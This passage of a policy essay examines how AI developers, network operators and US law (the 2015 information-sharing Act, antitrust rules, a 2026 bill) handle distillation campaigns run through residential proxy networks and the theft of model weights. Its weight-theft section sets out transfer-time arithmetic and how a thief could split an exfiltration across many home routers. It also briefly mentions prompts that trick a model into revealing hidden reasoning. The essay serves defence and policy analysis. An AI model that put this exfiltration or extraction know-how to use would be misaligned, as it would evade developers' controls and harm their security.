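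If a collector did use such a network, an operator could cut off its control server, which no developer can do. Suppose Anthropic gives an operator a list of 1,000 home addresses behind a group of fraudulent accounts. The operator searches its connection records for a machine that all those homes contact and finds the control server. It then null-routes the server's address, which cuts the server off from every device whose connection crosses the operator's network, including devices that Anthropic never noticed. Other operators would have to do the same, since no operator carries all the traffic. Even Lumen could see only 8.5 million of what it estimated were 10 to 11 million IPIDEA devices.

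The collector's accounts would still work after a proxy network was taken down. The proxy accounts used against Claude needed a login and a means of payment as well as an IP address, and a takedown removes only the address. The collector could connect through another network within hours, so the developer would have to close the accounts at about the same time as the takedown.

### Why blocking addresses is blunt

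Defenders can also block the home IP addresses, but lists of them go out of date quickly. Raptor Train's hijacked devices stayed active for an average of 17 days. If devices drop out at a steady rate, about a third of a list is useless after a week and four fifths after 28 days, the length of the hypothetical response described earlier. The control servers lasted about 77 days on average, so roughly 70 percent of a list of them would still be valid after 28 days.

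*Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices*, published in April 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies, sixteen in all from ten countries, warns that fixed block lists are becoming less effective. Hackers can route their attacks through any of several networks, each with perhaps hundreds of thousands of devices, and new devices replace those that owners patch or unplug. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the security company GreyNoise studied four billion hostile sessions and found that controls based on an IP address's reputation failed 78 percent of the time against residential proxies.

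Some security tools automatically trust popular domains, which can let malicious traffic through. One of the Raptor Train botnet's control domains became so busy that it entered Cisco's and Cloudflare's lists of the million most popular domains, so the botnet's growth helped to hide it.

Blocking also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Several households or many mobile customers may share one public address, and a provider may give a blocked address to a different customer the next day. The FBI (2026) lists digital picture frames, tablets and TV streaming boxes among the devices that proxy networks use. Their owners may have bought a device with malware already on it or installed a free app. Google notes that providers may flag or block the owners' own traffic as a result. Some proxy customers also have legitimate reasons to use the networks.

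The agencies suggest that companies consider whether to expect connections from home broadband addresses, and that larger companies admit remote workers only from approved addresses. This works for a company's internal network, but an AI developer sells to the public and expects customers to connect from home. The developer could more sensibly treat a known proxy address as a reason to check an account's payment details and behavior.

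An operator with better information about its customers can block more precisely. In late January 2026, a think tank reported that Russian forces were using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to control drones in Ukraine. Within a week, Uren reports, SpaceX cut service to terminals there that moved faster than 75 kilometers an hour. This stopped the drones but also affected Ukrainian forces in fast vehicles, so SpaceX planned to limit service to authorized terminals registered to Ukrainians. Reports that Russians had black-market terminals went back to April 2024, so most of the delay came before SpaceX decided to act. A home internet provider would have a harder job, because a hijacked device belongs to a genuine customer, and communications privacy law limits how closely the provider may monitor that customer's traffic.

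### Stolen weights and the time to copy them

As of December 2025, no theft of an AI model's weights had been publicly confirmed, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since a company may not notice a theft or may not disclose it.

Weight theft would give a network operator a different task, because a thief who copies weights over the internet has to move one very large file out of the developer's network. Stopping that transfer halfway should also help more than stopping a distillation campaign halfway, since a model missing half its weights is unlikely to work.

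But there is very little time. A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, and the transfer time is that number divided by the connection speed.

| Speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | About 9 days |
| 0.2 megabits per second | About 15 months |

The Raptor Train takedown came about 14 months after Lumen discovered the botnet, long enough for a thief with a 1-gigabit connection to copy the file more than 4,000 times. Even at 10 megabits per second, the transfer would finish before a court process that takes months. The takedown would have come in time only if the thief had sent the file at about 0.2 megabits per second, which is too slow for ordinary video. Several terabytes would still take only hours at 1 gigabit per second.

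A thief could also use a proxy network to disguise the transfer. The NCSC and its partners write that Chinese hackers use these networks to carry stolen data out, usually through a device in the same region as the victim. Lumen therefore advises companies to look for large outgoing transfers even when the destination is nearby. Suppose the thief splits a terabyte among 100 home routers that each receive 10 megabits per second. The transfer takes 2.2 hours, and each router receives only 10 gigabytes, about the size of a few films. The homes' internet providers would have little reason to notice. The developer, or the operator that carries its outgoing traffic, is more likely to notice because it can see the total.

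The developer can slow the theft by limiting how fast data may leave the servers that hold the weights. With a limit of 10 megabits per second on all outgoing traffic combined, the 100 routers wouldn't speed up the transfer, which would again take about nine days. That is long enough for an alarm, a phone call to the operator and a null route, if the two companies have agreed beforehand who may order the block.

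## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A developer that spots a collector can warn others only as fast as its lawyers allow. The main American law meant to speed up that decision is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (6 U.S.C. 1501 and following). Congress passed it in December 2015 to address concerns that kept companies from sharing information. Earlier that year, the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* (2015) described fears that information given to the government could be released through a public-records request, cause a company to lose its intellectual property rights, help a regulator punish the company, or expose people's private details.

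### What companies may monitor and share

The Act lets a private company do three things for a cybersecurity purpose, which the U.S. Code (2024) defines as protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability. The company may monitor its own systems, and another organization's with that organization's written consent. It may operate defensive measures, such as a firewall rule that blocks a type of malicious traffic. It may also exchange those measures and "cyber threat indicators" with other companies and the government.

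An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat or vulnerability, such as the addresses of the servers that control a botnet. A whole hard drive or a bulk copy of network logs may contain too much other information to qualify, according to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). A developer therefore can't count on the Act's protection if it gives a rival its complete logs to search for the collector. The developer's analysts first have to pick out the relay addresses and other traces, which takes time.

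These permissions apply "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The two departments read that phrase as overriding conflicting federal and state laws, including state privacy laws. Their guidance isn't binding, so a court could interpret the phrase more narrowly. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the wording as critical because it assured companies that they could share without risking crippling lawsuits.

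### Liability, antitrust and disclosure

If someone sues a company for monitoring or sharing that followed the Act, the court must promptly dismiss the case. This protection covers sharing between two companies, despite the former DHS official's doubts. It also covers sharing with an ISAC, and the company stays protected even if the ISAC later mishandles the information. Sharing with the Frontier Model Forum would presumably be protected too, since it is a private body.

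The dismissal rule doesn't cover what a recipient does with shared information. Suppose OpenAI sends Anthropic a list of suspicious accounts, Anthropic closes them, and one belongs to an honest customer. The Act would stop a lawsuit over the warning but not one over the closure. Altering the answers a suspected collector receives, as the September advisory recommends, may not count as a defensive measure under the Act, because the definition excludes anything that substantially harms another party's systems or data. Slightly worse answers probably don't do that, but answers designed to spoil a rival's model might.

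The Act also exempts companies from federal antitrust law when they exchange indicators and defensive measures, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. But section 1507(e) rules out price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of customer lists, among other things. A list of 500 suspicious accounts is in one sense a customer list, and a reseller that several developers cut off in the same week might call it a boycott. The developers could reply that they exchanged only what they needed to identify a threat, but that works only if distillation counts as a threat. If it doesn't, the exemption doesn't apply and they would face the ordinary antitrust rules.

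Information that a company shares with the government under the Act is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Agencies may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, and the company doesn't give up trade secret protection or legal privileges by sharing it. A developer could therefore tell CISA about a weakness in its identity checks without a journalist obtaining the description through a records request.

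### The government's portal

To get the liability protection for sharing with the government, a company normally has to use a system that CISA runs for DHS. The company can fill in a web form, send CISA an email, or join Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which exchanges indicators between computers in a standard format. DHS automatically relays the indicators to the Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and Treasury departments and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. AIS also sends them to its other participants, and names the source only if the source agrees.

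A company that goes to the FBI or the NSA first doesn't normally get this liability protection, even if the agency immediately forwards the information to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The company still has the Act's other protections, and DHS and the Department of Justice write that reporting a crime generally doesn't create liability anyway. Once the company has used the portal, it can discuss the same indicator with other agencies and stay protected. A developer in a hurry would therefore do best to email CISA before calling the FBI.

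### Removing personal data

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows to be personal and that isn't directly related to a cybersecurity threat. It can do this by hand or with software. In the departments' example of a phishing email, the company may share the sender's address but usually not the recipients' names. By the same logic, a developer could share the payment card behind forty fraudulent accounts but would have to remove the names of honest customers who used the same relay. Prompts need more care because users' messages are more likely to contain sensitive information. With good software, a company could prepare a list in minutes, if the Act covers it.

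### Whether the Act covers distillation

The Act covers AI-related information only if it qualifies as an indicator or a defensive measure, according to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025). FMG Law tells companies the same thing. Whether the Act covers information about distillation depends mainly on what counts as a "cybersecurity threat".

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. The definition excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" or of a consumer licensing agreement. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice, citing a Senate report, add that authorized activity such as very heavy use of bandwidth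 isn't a threat, even if it happens to cause harm.

Despite the exclusion, an action that breaks the terms can still be a threat if it also meets the main definition. The Act doesn't define "consumer". A monthly chatbot subscription presumably comes with consumer terms, whereas a company that buys API access signs a business contract. The exclusion might therefore apply to a transfer station's pooled subscriptions but not to its API accounts, although both serve the same campaign.

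The Act probably doesn't cover a researcher who opens a paid account in his own name and uses the answers to train a competing model, even if the terms forbid it. He has damaged nothing and has seen only the answers that the developer sold him. If he signed a business contract, the exclusion may not apply, but his conduct still has to meet the main definition. The developer has a stronger case if the researcher's prompts trick the model into revealing reasoning that the developer hides from users, because this arguably breaches its confidentiality.

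If he opens the account with a false identity because the developer doesn't serve companies in his country, he has also got past a check. The developer can argue that his access was unauthorized and that copying the model's abilities exposes something confidential. A skeptic can reply that the service answered him as designed, and that few would call people who break a social network's terms by giving a false name a threat to its computers. The argument for coverage under the Act is stronger in a real campaign, where an operator may run 25,000 accounts through relays and replace each one the developer bans.

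The developer may be able to avoid this argument, because an indicator can also describe a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. A vulnerability doesn't have to harm a system, and it can be a weakness in a "process, or procedure", which might include an identity check. The developer could then tell its rivals how the fraudsters got through. But the rule on personal data exempts only information directly related to a threat. If distillation isn't a threat, the developer might have to remove the real names and payment details that link the accounts, which may be the most useful part of the warning.

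A break-in to copy weights is much easier to classify than distillation. The intruder enters the system without permission and takes confidential information, and the departments say the definition clearly covers theft of information by hackers. An employee who copies the weights for a bribe should count too, although the company would have to leave most of his personnel file out of any warning. The Act therefore protects warnings about weight theft more clearly than warnings about distillation, even though warnings help less against weight theft.

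No court is known to have ruled on whether distillation is a cybersecurity threat. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need. Even so, he said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that Congress should "absolutely" add definitions for things like distillation attacks. The argument that the existing definitions don't cover distillation can draw on descriptions of the campaigns as terms-of-service violations. AFCEA, for instance, writes in its summary of the September advisory that the Chinese companies violate the American companies' terms of service by using aggregators that scramble user metadata.

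Sharing outside the Act isn't illegal in itself, but the company then has to rely on other laws. Uncertainty about whether the Act applies matters most early in a campaign. A developer that has found forty suspicious accounts may not know whether their owners lied about who they are, and may need another company's records to find out. Its lawyers then have to decide whether the Act protects the exchange before they have the facts needed to tell.

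### The lapses since 2025

Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term, which ended on September 30, 2025. Congress has since extended it three times, each time in a government funding bill.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | Restored by the first extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed again |
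| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | Restored by the second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | Third extension, signed September 2 |

The first lapse lasted as long as the shutdown, 43 days according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. Several of the campaigns in the September advisory date from about the same time, though there is no public evidence that the lapse delayed a warning about them.

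Wiley Rein describes the February renewal as retroactive to September 30, 2025, so companies that shared during the gaps may have ended up protected. But a lawyer who had to approve a warning in October 2025 couldn't have known that Congress would later cover that period. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes that Congress changed only the expiry date, not the definitions.

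### Senator Paul's objection and the ten-year renewal

A longer renewal has support in both parties. In 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill to renew the Act through 2035. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the equivalent Senate committee, has sponsored two bipartisan bills with the same end date. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs that Senate committee, has blocked a long-term renewal.

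Paul told Roll Call that he would support one if it included his amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to CISA's attempts under the Biden administration to influence how platforms moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters has accused him of confusing the agency with the law that shares its initials. The criticism has some merit, because the Act covers technical indicators and its definition of a threat already excludes actions that the First Amendment protects. But Paul may understand the difference and see a law that many colleagues want as his best chance to pass the amendment.

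Supporters have also tried to renew the Act through the annual defense bill. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, 2026, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk reports that it would also define AI and critical infrastructure, update the government's sharing procedures and guidance, and require the government to maintain its ability to share indicators in real time. The updated guidance could address whether distillation is a threat, which a definition of AI wouldn't settle.

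On November 1, 35 business associations urged congressional leaders to keep section 1706 in the final bill. The Senate had not yet begun debating its own version, because a vote to start debate had failed in July. The Democrats who voted against it did so for reasons other than the Act; their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost.

Short extensions have been easier to pass. The Senate approved the extension to December 11 by 90 votes to 6, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs*. But the dispute over Iran has also complicated talks on the next funding bill. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that the White House has suggested a stopgap that could run until March 31. Congress had still not reached a deal on December 1, according to IBTimes UK's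 *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Unless Congress extends the Act again, its protections will lapse for a third time after December 11.

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, so Paul will lose the chairmanship and much of his power to block a renewal. Peters is retiring, and the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, co-sponsored his original ten-year bill.

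### Whether the lapses reduced sharing

The available evidence doesn't show a collapse in sharing after the Act first expired, though some had predicted one. Before the expiry, a congressional staffer quoted in CNAS (2026) expected "maybe an 80 to 90 percent reduction" in the flow of information about cyber threats. In January 2026, Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* described the effect of the 2025 lapse as apparently limited. In October, Daniel said he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. Neither gave before-and-after counts, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the Act soon.

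This evidence may not apply to AI companies. Daniel runs an alliance whose members already have routines for sharing, and he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. AI developers are newer to sharing and need to share mostly with each other. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* warned that the lapse raised the legal risk particularly for sharing among private companies. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information by April 2026, when the Act had less than six months left. The Forum's 2025 agreement may have made them less dependent on the Act.

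Days before the Act first expired, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) warned that CISA had no final plan for AIS after that date. Daniel has since noticed fewer alerts from CISA, but he attributes this to cuts in staff and money, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of the lapses. A future lapse could also affect Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. In a July letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry associations wrote that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections.

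### Privacy objections

Congress passed the Act "despite sharp criticism from privacy advocates", Lathrop writes in the *Hastings Law Journal*. The main concerns in 2015 were what personal information companies would share and what the government would do with it. Parts of the Act support these concerns. A company has to remove only personal information that it knows is unrelated to a threat, so it can leave in details it doesn't recognize as personal. DHS automatically relays indicators to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Agencies may also use indicators to prosecute certain crimes besides hacking, such as identity fraud and espionage.

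Defenders of the Act can reply that indicators are mostly technical and that AIS's standard fields limit how much personal information a company can send. Inspectors general have reviewed the program without finding that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act. In 2025, DHS OIG found that CISA had met the Act's requirements. But inspectors general examine government agencies, and the Act doesn't require anyone to audit what two AI companies send each other.

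That gap matters more in distillation cases, because relay traffic comes from students and programmers who bought cheap access as well as from collectors. If one developer lists such a student as a suspect and another closes her account, she may never learn why. Adding distillation to the Act would make it easier for companies to warn each other but harder for her to sue over the warning. Congress could reduce that risk by covering only campaigns that involve deliberate account fraud, as critics of H.R. 8283 have suggested.

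## Antitrust law and cooperation between AI companies

If distillation isn't a cybersecurity threat under the 2015 Act, ordinary antitrust law applies to developers that warn each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone has much more freedom. Anthropic can generally refuse to serve a reseller it distrusts, but an agreement with OpenAI and Google that all three will refuse may be illegal.

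### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without asking what harm they did or why the companies made them. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They usually judge exchanges of information this way, considering whether the information would help rivals coordinate their prices or output, how recent and detailed it is, and how many companies share the market. The last factor counts against AI developers, because only a handful of companies sell frontier models.

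Safety is an awkward defense under the rule of reason, because courts look for benefits to competition, such as better products or lower costs. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably stops agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for any other benefit. A developer would probably do better to argue that keeping out fraudulent accounts protects its service and investment.

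A company that wins a private antitrust suit can collect three times its losses. That could make an in-house lawyer cautious about approving a warning even when a lawsuit is unlikely.

### Four acts in rising order of risk

Suppose Anthropic finds that a collector's requests share a prompt template, a timing pattern and three relay addresses. Sending this attack signature to OpenAI carries a low antitrust risk because it reveals nothing about Anthropic's prices or plans and very little about its customers.

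Suppose the requests lead to a reseller that pays Anthropic $200,000 a month. The reseller's name would let OpenAI search its own records immediately, but a sales team could also use the names of a rival's customers and what they spend. Anthropic can reduce this risk by leaving out the spending and sending the name, with the evidence of fraud, only to OpenAI's security staff. A court would probably accept that. But if both companies close the reseller's accounts on the same afternoon, the reseller could cite the message as evidence that they agreed to do it.

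An agreement among developers to refuse the reseller is a group boycott, which carries much more antitrust risk than separate decisions. When developers decide separately, one that finds the evidence weak can keep the customer, so an honest reseller still has a supplier while it clears its name. A joint decision removes that protection and can put the reseller out of business in a day.

The Supreme Court considered a similar boycott in 1941, when members of a dress designers' guild refused to sell to shops that also sold copies of their designs. The guild said it was fighting piracy, but the Court held the boycott illegal and said it would be illegal even if the copying broke state law. Courts now condemn fewer kinds of boycott without a full inquiry, so developers would have a better chance today, especially against a reseller that uses false identities. The similarity could still hurt them,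 because a Chinese company that distills Claude also sells a cheaper competing product, and a joint defense against distillation would also hinder a competitor.

Developers can lawfully get part of the same result by sharing evidence and deciding separately how to act on it. If Anthropic sends its evidence on Monday, OpenAI might close the reseller's accounts on Wednesday while Google keeps the customer. The collector can then move its requests to Gemini. Deciding separately therefore slows the response somewhat and may leave the collector with a model it can still use.

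Agreeing on prices or release dates carries the most antitrust risk. Developers that jointly raised subscription prices to squeeze out resellers would be fixing prices, whatever their reason. If they agreed to hold back new models for 60 days so that collectors couldn't distill them, they would be limiting what customers can buy. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat agreements to slow AI development as restrictions on output or innovation.

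### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

Companies had similar worries a decade earlier, when lawyers advised some of them that sharing threat information about ordinary cyberattacks with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. On April 10, 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint policy statement to reassure them. The agencies wrote that properly designed sharing of threat information "is not likely to raise antitrust concerns", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock* (2014). Bill Baer, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called the point an antitrust "no-brainer", according to The National Law Review's *DOJ (Department of Justice) and FTC (Federal Trade Commission) Opine on Information*.

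The Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement* explains that the agencies reasoned that threat information is usually technical and limited in kind, and very different from prices, output or business plans. The agencies expected companies to adopt safeguards that limit the exchange of commercially sensitive information, and warned them not to use threat sharing as a cover for fixing prices or dividing markets.

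An attack signature from a distillation campaign fits this reasoning well. A reseller's name fits less well, because according to Mondaq the agencies contrasted threat information with sensitive subjects such as customers, prices and costs. The statement is about sharing information, so it gives no assurance to developers that cut off a reseller together. The agencies also had attacks on networks in mind, not distillation.

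Even where the statement applies, it describes only how two federal agencies intend to enforce the law. Courts may find it persuasive, but a reseller can still sue. Braverman (2014), in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, adds that the statement doesn't reduce liability under privacy laws.

The agencies' broader 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors might have filled some of the gaps, but the agencies withdrew them without a replacement in the last weeks of the Biden administration, as the free-market research group CEI complained. ProMarket reports that the agencies asked for public comments on new guidance in February 2026.

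Officials then gave mixed signals. On April 16, ten days after Bloomberg reported the exchange between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, acting antitrust chief Omeed Assefi said he wanted to make sure AI companies weren't "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A week later, in its memorandum on distillation, the White House promised to help companies coordinate.

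### Schnabel and Crane's case for a new law

In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane argue that uncertainty about antitrust law deters useful cooperation. AI security risks can require companies to contact each other at short notice, but whether antitrust law allows this depends on the facts of each case. In-house lawyers therefore can't give technical staff general permission to call their counterparts at a rival. Busy researchers may not think a legal review is worth the trouble, and startups have fewer lawyers to ask.

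The best evidence that antitrust law has discouraged AI companies from cooperating against distillation comes from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director. He told Congress in June 2026 that the law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Meserole wants legal guidance for his members, which gives him a reason to emphasize the problem, but he was also in a position to know what they had discussed.

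Since at least April, three American companies had been exchanging information to detect distillation, so Schnabel and Crane go too far when they write that American companies are not collaborating to stop it. Meserole's account suggests a narrower problem, that the companies shared information but did not plan a joint response.

A joint response might include coordinating the timing of releases. If several developers have comparable new models, a collector needs access to only one of them, so a developer that limits its own release to trusted partners gains little unless the others do the same. Schnabel and Crane concede that an agreement to limit releases could be illegal per se. They also argue that new guidance from the antitrust agencies wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims.

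They support the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which members of both parties introduced on July 23, 2026, as S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House. They developed their own proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral about the bill.

### What the bill would allow

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or assistance on a "covered" AI security risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use or development of AI to reduce such a risk, if they first notified the head of the Antitrust Division in writing of the risk and the planned restrictions. The bill sets no waiting period after the notice, so they could act the same day.

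Covered risks include help with building weapons, threats to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over an AI system. They also include theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, if it poses a significant threat to national security.

That wording could cause problems, because companies such as MiniMax and Moonshot are not obviously arms of the state, and the September advisory did not say that the Chinese government directed their campaigns. The developers could reply that the definition covers the "potential" for such distillation, so they wouldn't have to prove who was behind a particular campaign. They could also argue that a distilled model without safeguards might help someone build a weapon, which is a covered risk no matter who copies the model.

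To qualify for the exemption, a company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and, except for an insubstantial part of its conduct, only for a security purpose. A company that received information would need internal controls to prevent other uses of it. The attorney general could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law, including good-faith conduct if it was likely to increase the overall security risk.

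The bill would treat the four acts very differently from the 2014 statement.

| Act | 2014 statement | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an attack signature | Unlikely to raise concerns | Exempt |
| Sharing a suspect customer's name | Unclear | Exempt if it relates to a covered risk |
| Jointly refusing a reseller | Not covered | Unclear |
| Agreeing on prices | Warned against | Still illegal |
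| Agreeing on release dates | Not covered | Exempt after notice to the Justice Department |

The uncertainty about resellers comes from the bill's drafting. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists boycotts among the things that would stay illegal, but that sentence applies only to the clause on sharing. Developers could argue that cutting off a reseller "limits the use" of their models, which the other clause allows after notice. A court might well reject that argument, and a cautious lawyer would probably not rely on it. So the bill may not settle whether developers can cut off resellers, the step that matters most for closing a collector's remaining routes.

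Schiff's office also writes that existing law protects sharing information about cyber threats but offers no equivalent protection for AI threats. That claim is too strong for weight theft, which the 2015 Act fairly clearly covers. Whether the Act also covers distillation is disputed.

### Why antitrust officials doubt that companies need an exemption

Objections increased after September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI and a limited antitrust exemption to let companies cooperate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied three days later: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that large companies could use the rules to keep out smaller competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies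 share this worry. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor under Biden, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products and make no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division in the same years, said AI companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products. He added that legitimate cooperation on security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it.

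Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who now heads the division, also thought the existing rules could accommodate safety work, according to Mondaq. But he was open to clarifying them. On September 17 he said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

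The two sides are partly arguing about different acts. Amodei's proposal concerned the pace of development, which is close to an agreement on output. Kanter's remark about legitimate cooperation would cover sharing a list of relay addresses, and Schnabel and Crane also presume that existing law permits some sharing. The two sides differ mainly over whether companies can safely rely on that. Kanter is probably right that the law allows such sharing, but a reseller could still sue, and as a former official he can't speak for the government.

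In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about AI companies jointly slowing the release of new capabilities. Most of them opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The answers are weaker evidence of how the experts would judge a warning about fraudulent accounts. The bill covers both joint slowdowns and information sharing, and a version limited to sharing might meet less resistance.

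### The defense bill and the open-weight trade

Supporters have tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defense bill. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered an early version on June 18 in an amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33 (2026). It would have required companies to notify the attorney general and the FTC before a joint delay, and either could have ended the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill removed the FTC's role and gave companies a firmer defense by requiring the attorney general to make the case in court.

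*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption survived later negotiations. Lawmakers were still working on the bill in late November, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff).

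The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that developers who claim the safe harbor be required in return to release capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They would release the models on a predictable schedule, after an independent evaluation of the risks. The think tank wants American models to compete with Chinese ones. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American models.

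This would answer part of Ferguson's objection, because smaller companies could build on the released models. But it would tie a security measure to a costly business decision. A developer that refused to publish a model would lose the safe harbor, and its competitors might lose its warnings. The institute also acknowledges that few models could compete with Chinese ones and also be published safely and without harming the developers' intellectual property.

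### How much time antitrust doubt costs

No public account of a distillation campaign records how many days companies waited for antitrust advice before sharing a warning. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that antitrust concerns do harm mostly by leading companies to narrow, delay or never begin collaborations. That is plausible, but such harm is hard to measure. The center's example is a 2025 safety evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's publicly released models. Antitrust concerns may explain the limit, though both companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

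Meserole's testimony describes the closest thing to a documented delay. The Forum's members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025, and by June 2026 they had still not discussed how to jointly counter distillation. Antitrust doubt could account for at most those 15 months, and possibly less, since the members may not have wanted to start that discussion in 2025.

Other evidence suggests that doubt about antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began their exchange without a new antitrust exemption, and OpenAI worked with outside providers to stop a campaign within four days of its surge in July. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies have more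 room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Companies can also ask the government about a proposed arrangement in advance. In a business review, the Justice Department examines the proposal and states in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge the arrangement. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Schnabel and Crane write that both procedures often take months, which is too long for a company that needs an answer during a campaign.

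But developers need the letter only once for each arrangement, and they can request it before a campaign begins. If the Forum's members had applied when they announced their agreement in March 2025, even a six-month review would have ended that September, before the agencies say Alibaba and MiniMax began distilling American models. Later warnings that followed the approved procedure would have needed only a brief check. The department can also work faster. In March 2020, the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about COVID-19 and public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

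Woodward said on September 17 that no frontier developer had asked to meet with his office about the matter. Three weeks later, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. If antitrust doubt had been delaying urgent warnings about distillation, someone would probably have asked for a business review of those warnings long before.

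The companies may have had reasons not to ask the department for a letter. They would have to describe their plans to officials who might later investigate them, and an unfavorable answer would be worse than uncertainty. The department also normally publishes its letters, so collectors could read them. Even so, antitrust doubt probably adds little time to sharing attack signatures under an existing agreement, and perhaps days to sharing customers' names. It discourages joint refusals the most. A favorable letter could make those safer, but the reseller could still sue.

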